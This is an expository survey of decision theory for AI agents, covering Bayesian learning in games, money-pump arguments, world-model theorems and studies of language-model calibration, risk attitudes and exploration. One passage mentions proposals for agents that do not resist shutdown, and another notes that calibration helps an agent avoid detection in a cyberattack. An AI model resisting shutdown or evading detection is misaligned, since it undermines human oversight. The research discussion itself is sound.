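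In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) completed the proof that Bayesian players with such an oracle meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. They note that the 2016 paper hadn't fully proved this. No program can compute a reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles can be computed in the limit, as can the weakly optimal agent described earlier. All players must also use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify when the players are people. Kosoy and Pathak still consider the problem open for general and natural classes. Robust bandits avoid the problem because their hypotheses don't have to describe the other player completely.

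The theorem also requires players to know which game they are playing. If they don't, a dogmatic prior can keep them from learning. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player at matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the other always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins the rest. Either could win every round by changing its strategy, but each believes that any change would probably bring a reward of 0 forever.

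Players that use Thompson sampling do better here, because they keep exploring. The probability that each is playing a nearly best response tends to 1, even if they don't initially know that other players exist. This guarantee depends on asymptotic optimality, so it doesn't protect the players from traps, and they may never learn how the others would respond to moves that nobody makes.

### Agents that reason about similar agents

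*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two copies of an AI model in the prisoner's dilemma can then cooperate, because each expects the other to make the same choice.

With the payoffs above, let s be the probability that the other player makes the same choice. Cooperating is worth 3s, and defecting is worth s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s, so cooperation is better if s is above 5/7. Causal decision theory recommends defecting at any s. Meulemans and colleagues favor evidential decision theory. An agent that overestimates s will cooperate with a defector and get nothing.

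They prove that if the agents' hypotheses contain a grain of truth, the agents converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is then approximately a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar it is to the others. This is weaker than being a best response to the truth. They also show that a prior favouring simple descriptions of the world automatically makes an agent expect some similarity, since two similar agents take less space to describe than two different ones. They again need reflective oracles to get a grain of truth for such a broad prior.

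### What learners with low regret reach together

Agents can avoid the grain-of-truth problem by not trying to predict each other. A no-regret learner, such as an efficient algorithm for adversarial bandits, only makes sure that its average regret against the best single action tends to 0. If two such learners play a zero-sum game against each other, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. The poker programs found their initial strategies by playing against themselves with a method of this kind.

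In other games, no-regret learners may reach something weaker. Suppose two agents want to update the same database at once, and each can proceed or yield. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the agent that picks the row.

| | Other yields | Other proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Proceed | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A scheduler picks at random among the three cells in which at least one agent yields, and privately tells each agent its own move. An agent told to proceed knows that the other will yield, so proceeding earns it 7 and yielding would earn 6. An agent told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or proceed, so yielding earns it 4 on average and proceeding would earn 3.5. Neither gains by disobeying, and each averages 5. Robert Aumann called this kind of arrangement a correlated equilibrium in 1974. In the equilibrium where the agents randomise independently,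 each averages about 4.67.

Learners can approach a correlated equilibrium without a scheduler, because their shared history links their choices. Foster and Rakesh Vohra in 1997, and Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell in 2000, showed that the frequencies of joint moves approach the set of correlated equilibria if no player would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it used the first. Low regret against the best single action ensures only a looser form of equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing to one action before hearing the scheduler's advice.

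Neither result means an agent is playing well, because regret still doesn't account for how the other player would react to different moves. If the other agent always proceeds, an agent that always yields gets 2 per round and has no regret, because proceeding would have earned 0. But if the other agent is also a no-regret learner, it would start to yield if the first agent kept proceeding. After some collisions that earn it 0, the first agent would get 7 in most rounds.

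### Opponents who predict the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of an environment that responds to the agent's policy. A self-driving car chooses each day at random between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, so this experiment may favour careful driving. But if every car of this type drives carefully and other drivers know it, they may cut in front more often. Journeys then take much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

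Value-based learners estimate the future reward of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. If such a learner's policy converges and its estimates become accurate, the policy is provably ratifiable, which means that every action it takes is a best action in an environment that expects that policy.

A ratifiable policy can be far from the best one. In one version of Newcomb's problem, an agent takes only the closed box with probability p, and the predictor knows p. Taking only the closed box earns 10p on average and taking both earns 10p + 5, so the policy earns 5 + 5p on average. The best policy is to take only the closed box every time, which earns 10. But whatever p is, taking both boxes seems to earn 5 more, so a learner that keeps exploring can settle only on taking both, which earns 5. A learner that stops exploring early may stay with one box, because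 it never finds out that taking both would earn more.

There can also be several ratifiable policies. If the agent plays the data-format game against an opponent that uses the same policy, always choosing B is ratifiable, although always choosing A would earn twice as much.

In other problems, the learner may never settle on a policy. In "Death in Damascus", a man chooses between two cities, and Death waits in the one where he predicts the man will go. If surviving is worth 10, the best policy is to toss a fair coin, which earns 5 on average and is also ratifiable. But a common type of learner takes the action with the highest estimated value almost every time, so it can't settle on a fair coin toss. Learners that randomise more smoothly can find the right mixture in some problems, such as rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy. However, Bell and colleagues constructed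 a problem with three actions in which such a learner moves away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it gets close.

Developers can avoid the mistake in Newcomb's problem by comparing whole policies instead of single actions. Always taking one box would score 10 and always taking both would score 5. Aryal and colleagues' program compared policies this way with known payoffs. When the payoffs are unknown, each policy has to stay in place long enough for others to respond to it. For the self-driving cars, this could mean using different driving styles in different cities until local drivers learn what to expect.

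## Whether a trained agent can be described as maximising expected utility

Someone who writes a planning program knows what it maximises, because the utilities and probabilities are in the code. Nobody writes them into a language model that has learned to act as an agent. If people call such an agent an expected-utility maximiser, they may mean any of three things:

- the agent computes expected utilities and picks the action with the highest;
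- the agent chooses as if it had done this computation;
- the agent ought to choose this way.

Savage's theorem shows only that an agent whose preferences meet his postulates chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. That description can fit an agent perfectly and still be uninformative. For example, it fits an agent that acts at random, if the utility function gives every outcome the same value. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a random policy to argue that theorems like Savage's don't show what an agent has learned about its environment.

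The most disputed postulate is completeness, which requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose an agent has no preference between two plans for moving a database. Plan A is fast but loses some old logs, and plan B is slow but keeps them. If the agent were indifferent between the plans, a $100 discount on plan A would be enough to make it choose A. If it still has no preference after the discount, its preferences are incomplete.

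Having to choose between two options doesn't create a preference for one of them, though *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports that people often defend completeness by saying that everyone makes a choice in the end. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that a person who has to pick between incomparable options may pick differently on different days, and that a system that learns from those picks will then treat the person as irrational. Developers often train language models on comparisons in which a person must choose one of two answers.

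*Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) describes theories that represent incomplete preferences by a set of expected utilities instead of one. These theories work like Bewley's rule, except that the members of the set may differ in utilities as well as probabilities.

### Money pumps

The best-known argument that an agent should maximise expected utility is that it could otherwise lose money and gain nothing. Suppose an agent prefers tool X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and pays $1 for any swap it prefers. If it starts with X, it could swap X for Z, Z for Y and Y for X, which would leave it with the same tool and $3 less.

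1. It pays $1 to swap X for Z.
2. It pays $1 to swap Z for Y.
3. It pays $1 to swap Y for X.

The agent ends up with its original tool and $3 less. Philosophers call this a money pump. An agent that foresees all three offers could refuse the first, but more elaborate pumps also work on some agents with foresight.

Incomplete preferences allow a similar loss. Suppose the agent starts with A+, the discounted fast plan.

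1. Someone offers B for A+. The agent doesn't prefer A+ to B, so it may accept.
2. Someone offers A for B. The agent doesn't prefer B to A, so it may accept again.

The agent now has the fast plan without the discount, although it could have kept the discount by doing nothing. Its preferences allow these swaps but don't require them, so this pump is weaker than the one with the three tools. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a set of personal notes on a book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, points out that his pumps for other axioms presuppose complete preferences, so they depend on this one.

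### Avoiding the pump without complete preferences

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no theorem proves that an agent is liable to choose a dominated strategy unless it acts as an expected-utility maximiser. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is sure to do better. Writers on AI safety had for years cited supposed proofs, which they called "coherence theorems". The theorems they cited derive expected utility from axioms, but they don't show that an agent that violates the completeness axiom must choose a dominated strategy.

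The agent can avoid exploitation by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, it refuses to trade B for A, because A is worse than A+. The philosopher Adam Bales also argued in 2023 that an AI system can avoid exploitation without acting as if it maximised expected utility.

An agent that swaps only for something it strictly prefers would keep A+ in the pump above. But suppose it starts with A and can swap A for B and then B for A+. It doesn't prefer B to A, so it refuses the first swap and never gets A+. To avoid this, the agent has to compare whole plans. It can then rule out keeping A, because another plan leads to A+.

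Critics reply, among other things, that the agent's choice between B and A now depends on A+, which is no longer available. The same objection applies to an agent that commits to a plan under maximin expected utility. Software can easily remember rejected options, but a designer may not want old offers to determine new choices.

Another answer is that the policy makes the agent behave more like a maximiser over time. Once it has given up A+ for B, it always refuses A, as if it preferred B to A. After enough such refusals, an observer of a single run might be unable to tell the agent from one with complete preferences. The observer would have to compare runs to see the difference, because in another run the agent might keep A+ and never take B. Some critics also find completeness a reasonable assumption for capable systems, and ask for a realistic example of a useful system without it. Some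 proposals for agents that don't resist shutdown rely on incomplete preferences, but they don't yet provide such an example.

Incomplete preferences also have a drawback that doesn't involve trading. Suppose the agent has two utility functions, one that values speed and one that values complete records.

| Option | Value for speed | Value for records |
|---|---|---|
| Fast plan | 10 | 0 |
| Slow plan | 0 | 10 |
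| Compromise | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between fast and slow | 5 | 5 |

Both utility functions rank the coin toss above the compromise, so the agent prefers the toss. But whichever plan the coin selects, fast or slow, the agent doesn't prefer that plan to the compromise.

This violates Negative Dominance, the principle that an agent may prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options, this principle conflicts with Independence, the axiom that a component common to two gambles shouldn't affect the choice between them. The paper proposes giving up Independence and keeping incomplete preferences. In *Ensemble Prospectism* (2016), Kaivanto instead uses a choice rule based on all the coherent ways of completing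 the agent's preferences, and claims that the rule is immune to a version of the money pump.

The exploitation argument therefore gives designers a good reason to make an agent avoid dominated plans, but it doesn't show that the agent needs a single utility function and a single prior.

### Utility over whole histories

Any agent can be described as maximising expected utility, even one that cycles through the three tools forever. Its policy has the highest possible expected utility under a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent follows that policy and 0 to every other history. For an agent that swaps X for Z, Z for Y and Y for X, this function amounts to a preference for swapping in that order. If the policy is random, a utility function that assigns 1 to every history works.

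We can test the claim that an agent maximises expected utility only if we limit in advance what the utility may depend on. Suppose an agent chooses once between each pair of five options. It makes ten choices, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible patterns. If utility depends only on the option and there are no ties, only 120 of these patterns are possible, one for each ranking of the options. An agent that chose at random would produce one of the 120 about 12% of the time. If utility may also depend on which pair the agent was offered, all 1,024 patterns fit, so no pattern of choices could count against the claim.

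Limits on the utility function also make predictions possible. If an agent's utility depends only on the final state of the database and the money spent, we can infer something about its choices in some tasks from its choices in others. A utility function built from the policy itself can't predict anything that the policy doesn't already specify. So a warning that an advanced agent will maximise expected utility predicts nothing about its behaviour unless it comes with some account of what the utility depends on.

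### Different beliefs behind the same choice

Even if simple utilities fit an agent's choices well, we can't tell from the fit what the agent believes. Suppose exactly one of two events, A and B, will occur, and an agent bets on A instead of B. The agent might assign A a probability of 0.6 and value the prizes equally. It might also assign A a probability of 0.4 but value a prize twice as much if A occurs, because 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 is more than 0.6 × 1.

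More bets wouldn't necessarily help. If everything the agent can win is worth 2.25 times as much when A occurs, a probability of 0.4 for A gives the same ranking of all bets as a probability of 0.6 with equal values. We can infer from choices only the product of a state's probability and the utilities in that state. We can multiply the utilities in one state by any positive number, divide that state's probability by the same number and rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1, without changing any choice. Savage gets a unique probability by assuming that the value of a consequence doesn't depend on the state. Benavoli and colleagues drop this assumption and learn the value of whole acts, so their method doesn't need to separate beliefs from utilities.

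The difference between an agent's probabilities and its utilities matters to anyone who wants to correct it. If the database agent tests a change instead of running it, it may assign a probability of 0.2 to a hidden dependency and the usual utility of −100 to an outage. Or it may assign a probability of 0.05 and a utility of −300, in which case Run scores 72.4 and Test scores 74.1. More data could correct a mistaken probability, but it wouldn't change the utility the agent assigns to an outage.

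### Measuring how closely choices track expected utility

Real agents make errors, so a strict test of the axioms will reject almost all of them. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proposes a measure of degree instead. If η_r is the expected utility of option r, the model assumes that the agent picks r with probability

P(r) = exp(α · η_r) / Σ exp(α · η_j), summed over the available options j.

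The best consequence has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The agent chooses at random when α = 0 and picks the best option more often as α grows. An agent with α = 20 picks the better of two options worth 0.7 and 0.6 about 88% of the time.

The observer doesn't know the expected utilities, so has to estimate the beliefs and utilities behind them along with α. In simulations with a known α, Helzner's method recovered it fairly well. Of 50 intervals that should each have a 90% chance of containing the true value, 45 contained it. The estimates of beliefs and utilities were imprecise, because a change in one could offset a change in the other.

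Choices with known odds depend on the agent's utilities but not on its beliefs, so in theory enough varied choices of this kind determine the utilities exactly. But in the simulations, replacing half of 50 uncertain choices with choices at known odds narrowed the intervals for the utilities by less than 1%. Doubling the number of uncertain choices from 25 to 50 reduced the typical error in the estimate of α by about 27%.

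Helzner then tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024 that newer ones have since replaced. In one task, the models chose which of several insurance claims to send for investigation. In the other, they chose between Ellsberg-style gambles on urns, some with unknown odds. Each model did each task at five sampling temperatures, which control how random its output is, and made about 300 choices at each. The table shows how much α changed for each unit of temperature.

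| Model and task | Estimated change in α | 90% interval | Probability that α falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

GPT-4o's choices tracked expected utility less closely at higher temperatures, as one would expect from more random output. The results for Claude are inconclusive. In the insurance task, the study could reliably detect only a fall of about 36 or more per unit, so it could have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's. The two models also had different temperature ranges.

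A high α doesn't show that a model has sensible beliefs. Each model first wrote an assessment of every claim or gamble, and Helzner's program turned each assessment into 32 numbers, from which it estimated the model's beliefs. Each task had only 30 items, so the program could give each item almost any expected utility. An agent that consistently preferred the claims with the longest descriptions might therefore get a high α.

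The method can't detect ambiguity aversion either, because an agent that assumes the worst about unknown odds may look like a maximiser with pessimistic beliefs. It also can't represent incomplete preferences, because it gives every option a single value. Helzner therefore uses α only to compare results within the same design, not as a general score for rationality.

### When competence requires a world model

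Other results start from how well an agent performs and don't assume that its preferences meet any axioms. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent with low regret across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model describes what would happen if someone intervened on a variable. The theorem assumes that the agent knows which change it faces.

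Richens and colleagues looked instead at an agent that pursues many goals in one unchanging environment. They assume that:

- the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can see the whole state;
- the transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other;
- the agent doesn't randomise;
- for every goal with up to n steps in sequence, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

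An observer can then work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a service that is down comes back each day with probability p if the agent waits. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways, by having the service come back at most k times over 50 such days of waiting or by having it come back more than k times. The agent's first action must show which it is aiming for.

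The agent can't influence the count, so it should aim for the more likely result. If p is 0.2, the chance of at most 9 recoveries is about 44% and the chance of at most 10 is about 58%. A perfect agent therefore switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k rises from 9 to 10. The observer can infer from this switch that p is close to 10/50 without looking inside the agent or watching the service.

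For a transition with true probability P, the error of the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.06 for goals of 100 steps and 0.006 for goals of 10,000 steps. An agent with only a tenth of the best achievable success rate must still have a fairly accurate model if its goals are long enough. At 10,000 steps, its bound is about 0.018. But an agent that considers only the next step needs no such model. Its choices show at most which action is more likely to work, and Richens and colleagues prove that these choices put no limit on the individual probabilities.

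In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered model was still accurate on average. As the agents learned to handle longer goals, its error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal length.

### Randomising agents, hidden states and memory

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below 1/2. An agent with δ = 1/2 could choose between any two alternatives by tossing a coin, so its choices would reveal nothing. Below that limit, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the bound is looser.

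Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent doesn't randomise. The observer can ask it to aim for either one recovery at the first attempt or s failures in a row. With p = 0.2, a perfect agent aims for the failures at s = 7, since 0.8^7 is about 0.21, and for the recovery at s = 8, since 0.8^8 is about 0.17. These two choices show that p is between about 0.188 and 0.203. By also varying the number of recoveries, the observer can make the error shrink roughly in proportion to (ln n)/n.

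The theorem for randomising agents also holds if the agent can't see the whole state, even though an agent that sees nothing can't tell where it is. It holds because the goals in the proof refer to the true states and have no time limit. After its first action, the agent can move at random until it has made enough attempts, and it may reach the goal without noticing. It only needs to know which count is more likely. Cifuentes points out that the agent might not need to know the true probabilities if the goals referred only to what it observes, and that the result might also fail if the agent were penalised for taking too long.

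These results assume that someone tells the agent its goal and that the environment stays the same. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has to work out from experience which of several environments it is in. Suppose the agent does maintenance for two companies whose systems show the same screen before a restart. At one company it should restart at once, and at the other it should first stop a second service. If the agent does nearly as well as possible at both, it must usually have different memories when it reaches that screen, because with identical memories it would choose the same action at both companies.

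The agent only needs to remember the differences between the companies that affect its actions. Yamin and colleagues need a stronger assumption to recover the local transition probabilities from its memory. The memory must also contain enough information to predict how well each action would serve a range of extra goals, which test what happens in the next step.

### Competent agents with poor beliefs

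An agent can meet the conditions of these theorems and still be badly wrong about rare events. Suppose a change exposes customer records with a probability of 0.001. With δ = 0.1 and goals of 100 steps, the error bound is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. The agent could act as if leaks never happened and still perform well enough to meet the conditions. It may also know little about parts of the environment that its goals don't involve, because the proof relies only on its competence at goals that test the transition in question.

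An agent that succeeds in one environment doesn't necessarily have a causal model either. Suppose server load and error rates always rise together. An agent may pursue its goals well without knowing which causes the other, but if someone limits the load, it will need to know. The 2025 theorem and its 2026 extension by Cifuentes also assume that every state can be reached from every other. This excludes traps, so neither result guarantees anything about what an agent knows of irreversible mistakes.

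Richens and colleagues add that the theorem shows that the policy contains the information, not that the agent plans with it. An agent can also have an accurate model but plan badly, so that its choices reveal less than it has learned. A language model could therefore perform a task well and still be overconfident when asked for a probability, so testing its actions doesn't replace testing its stated beliefs.

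## Testing the beliefs and choices of language-model agents

Developers can ask a language model how likely it is to succeed at a task, but the answer is useful only if it is accurate. Suppose an agent can attempt a task or defer to a person. Success is worth 10, failure is worth −90 and deferring is worth 0. With a probability p of success, attempting the task is worth 10p − 90(1 − p) = 100p − 90 on average, so the agent should attempt it only if p is above 0.9. If the agent estimates p at 0.95, it expects to gain 5. But if it succeeds at only 80% of such tasks, it loses 10 on average.

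If success gains g, failure loses c and deferring gives d, the agent should act when its probability of success, p, is above (c + d)/(c + g). When failure loses no more than success gains and deferring gives 0, the threshold is at most 0.5, so mistaking a p of 0.8 for 0.95 doesn't change the decision. Overconfidence does a lot of harm when failure is much worse than deferring.

Measuring accuracy isn't enough, because an agent's probabilities may contradict each other, its actions may not follow from them, and it may never collect the evidence it needs to improve them.

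### Whether stated probabilities are accurate

An agent's stated probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the events happen. For example, a calibrated agent succeeds at 80% of the tasks to which it gives a 0.8 probability of success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* with 1,140 short programming tasks. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each task before they tried it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones overestimated it by less, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

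An overconfident model may still estimate a lower chance of success on harder tasks. Barkan and colleagues measured this as the probability that a model gives a higher estimate for a random task it can solve than for a random task it can't, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5, and most of the models they tested scored higher.

Each model then received nine contract offers in a row, in 512 different sequences. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The model could solve half the tasks, and it saw the result of every contract it accepted. After nine contracts, every model still predicted success more than half the time. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of them by the fifth contract, and its profits rose, although it got no better at telling which tasks it could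 solve.

A model can earn more just by being more selective. Suppose its estimated chance of success is 0.95 on tasks it solves 70% of the time and 0.75 on tasks it solves 30% of the time, and the two kinds are equally common. If it accepts contracts with estimates above 0.5, it accepts all of them and earns nothing on average. Raising the threshold to 0.85 increases its average earnings to 20 cents per contract offered, although its estimates are as inflated as before.

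Working through longer tasks didn't make most models more realistic about their chances of success. Ten models tried to fix 499 problems in real software projects, using up to 70 tool calls each, and estimated their chance of success after every call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but also gained it slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others.

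These results have limits. In the first two experiments, Barkan and colleagues turned off extended reasoning, because a model could have used it to solve the task before giving its estimate. A test suite that rejects a correct program makes the model look more overconfident than it is. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so the results may not hold for models released in 2026.

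Better calibration can also make an agent more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues note that a failed step in a cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that can predict when it will fail is more useful to an attacker.

### Whether the probabilities fit together

An agent can be badly calibrated and still obey the rules of probability. Testing the rules requires several related questions. For the database agent, a developer could check that

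- the probabilities of success and failure add up to 1;
- "the service stays up and the records stay private" is no more probable than "the service stays up";
- the probability of two events together equals the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first.

These questions are best asked in separate conversations, since a model that can see its answer of 0.95 for success can subtract it from 1 to get the probability of failure. If it gives 0.95 for success in one conversation and 0.15 for failure in another, it is open to a Dutch book. Barkan and colleagues asked only for the probability of success, so their data can't show such contradictions.

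However, their data provide some evidence about whether the models' probabilities change over time as they should. A coherent agent can't expect its own estimate to rise. If it thinks it is equally likely to state 0.7 or 0.9 later, it should state 0.8 now. The Sonnet models' estimates rose on average, so an observer who had seen earlier runs could have predicted the change. This doesn't prove that the models were incoherent, because a coherent agent with false beliefs about the tasks could drift in the same way. A better test would be to show a model the records of its earlier runs and check whether the drift continues.

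Choices about the St Petersburg game show a clearer contradiction. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2^n dollars if the first heads comes on toss n. Each possible n adds $1 to the expected payoff, so the expected payoff is infinite, but people typically offer only a few dollars to play. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay. Twenty-six gave a finite amount at a temperature of 0.7, with a median of $10.

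Limiting the game to 20 tosses reduced its expected payoff to $21, and 26 of the 28 models then bid in line with that amount. The median bid for the full game was $10, so at least 11 models must have offered more for the shortened game. This makes no sense for an agent that prefers more money, because the full game pays at least as much however the coin falls. The models seem to have used the expected value when it was finite and a conventional small number when it was infinite.

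Huang and colleagues are mainly interested in whether the models decide as people do. By that standard, a bid of $21 counts as a failure, although an agent that cares only about average winnings should bid that amount. Asking the models to answer as a human decision-maker often lowered the bids but left most of the pattern unchanged.

### Whether actions follow from beliefs

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models acted on their stated probabilities. Helzner infers an agent's beliefs from its choices and written assessments, but these models stated a probability before each decision. A model that uses this probability should accept a contract when it is above some threshold and decline when it is below, though the threshold may depend on how much the model has earned so far. All the models followed such thresholds quite consistently.

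A threshold also tells us something about utility. Suppose a model that has earned nothing so far accepts a contract only if its probability of success is above 0.7. At exactly 0.7 it should be indifferent, so

0.7 · u(1) + 0.3 · u(−1) = u(0).

If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) = −2.33, so losing a dollar counts 2.33 times as much as gaining one. By this measure, every model was risk-averse. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates, and that they did badly because these estimates were too high.

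This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The paper credits the models because every utility function rises with profit, but the formula guarantees this for any thresholds between 0 and 1. The evidence therefore rests on how well the models kept to their thresholds, and a model that accepts nearly every contract can fit a low threshold almost perfectly. The instructions also told the models to decline any contract on which they weren't confident, which could raise the thresholds regardless of a model's attitude to risk. A model that states a probability of 0.7 and declines a contract might be averse to risk, or it might be acting on a lower probability than it states.

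Another approach is to give the models the odds and observe their choices. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, asked seven models to choose between lotteries. They fitted prospect theory to the choices. This theory describes human choice, with losses counting for more than equal gains and people distorting probabilities. A gain of x dollars has the value x^σ, and a loss of x dollars has the value −λ · x^σ. A coin toss that may lose $10 is therefore worth taking only if the possible win is above 10 · λ^(1/σ) dollars. The table applies this formula to four of the fitted models and to a human benchmark.

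| | λ | σ | Win needed to risk losing $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.63 | 0.67 | $42 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.00 | 0.45 | $222 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.50 | 0.50 | $23 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.21 | 0.60 | $14 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 0.53 | $3.50 |

If these figures are roughly right, replacing one model with another could greatly change how much risk an agent takes. But the theory fitted two of the seven models too poorly to use, and even the best fits improved on random guessing by only 22.5% on a standard measure. Wang and colleagues also forbade GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash to calculate expected values, so these two models may choose differently in ordinary use.

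People often express uncertainty in words, so Wang and colleagues also tested phrases such as "highly likely" in place of the numbers. They first estimated the probability that each phrase represented for each model. To do this, they offered the model a choice between a prize with a stated probability and the same prize with a chance described by the phrase, and looked for the stated probability at which it chose each option half the time. They then repeated the lotteries using phrases whose estimated probabilities were close to the original odds. The models' choices became less consistent, and the fitted values of λ and σ changed.

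They also rescaled the two probabilities in each lottery to add up to 1, so the experiment imposes this rule instead of testing whether the models obey it. For example, if a model took the two phrases to mean 40% and 70%, the rescaled probabilities would be about 36% and 64%.

In a survey that Wang and colleagues use, people took "very unlikely" to mean about 10% and "not likely" to mean about 20%. The database agent should switch from running a change to testing it at a risk of 12%, which lies between the two. A colleague's choice between these phrases could therefore decide whether the agent tests the change, so asking for a number is safer.

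### Whether the agent explores enough

To test exploration, researchers often give language models bandit problems as text. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) 50 rounds on each of 64 ten-armed bandits. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the smallest tried 40% of the arms on average and the other two tried 65%. When they didn't, all three tried only about 25%. The models mostly settled on the best arm they had found within the first ten rounds.

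The largest model failed even when it was given a method. When Schmied and colleagues told it to write out the upper-confidence method, calculate each arm's score and act on the result, it identified the arm with the highest score 87% of the time. In those cases, it picked that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it picked the arm with the highest score among those it had already tried. Tests therefore need to check an agent's actions even when its written reasoning is correct.

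When the model had to try every arm once, most of the problem went away, and the largest model did almost as well as the upper-confidence method. Giving the smallest model an extra reward during training for trying new arms raised the share of arms it tried from 50% to 70%. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, found that older models such as GPT-4 explored more efficiently when the prompt told them to find out which arm was best.

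But trying few arms isn't always a mistake. With 20 arms and 50 rounds, the two larger Gemma models had lower regret than the upper-confidence method, which uses 20 rounds to try every arm once. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short test. A real task may be just as short, though, which would leave less reason to explore.

Training can improve the average result while making some kinds of failure more common. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained two sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model on bandit problems and tested them on 64 new bandit problems for 300 rounds each. The table shows results for the larger model with five arms. An agent counts as abandoning the best arm if it never picks that arm from round 150 on.

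| Agent | Rounds in which it picks the best arm | Runs in which it abandons the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 63.1% | 0% |
| Model trained on examples of the upper-confidence method | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| Model rewarded for matching that method's choices | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| Upper-confidence method | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Always picking the highest average so far | 71.7% | 25.0% |

The rewarded model picked the best arm more often than the upper-confidence method it was copying, but it also abandoned that arm in six runs, compared with three for the method. This difference is too small to be reliable, but the model's written reasoning suggests a cause. The method gives each arm a bonus that grows slowly while the arm goes unused. The model usually wrote a formula in which the bonus depends only on how often the agent has used the arm. For an arm used four times, the method's bonus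 in this experiment is about 0.49 in round 50 and 0.60 in round 300. In the model's formula, the bonus stays at 0.32 however long the agent ignores the arm, so bad luck in the first few tries can rule out a good arm permanently.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the reward encouraged this. Later in a run, the upper-confidence method mostly picks the arm with the highest average, so a model can match most of its choices by doing the same. The model trained on examples made arithmetic errors on new bandits with negative rewards if all of its examples had rewards of 0 or 1.

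Agents' choices can also be compared with people's. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models two tasks that people had done in earlier experiments. In one, 45 people chose between two arms for ten rounds, and each arm's average reward stayed fixed. In the other, 31 people chose among four arms for 300 rounds, and the average rewards kept changing.

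Zhang and colleagues distinguished random exploration from directed exploration, in which an agent picks an arm because it is uncertain about that arm. Models that reasoned before choosing explored much as people did when there were two fixed arms. Reasoning helped less with four changing arms, and the models still did too little directed exploration. People had lower regret in this second task than both the models and the standard bandit algorithms.

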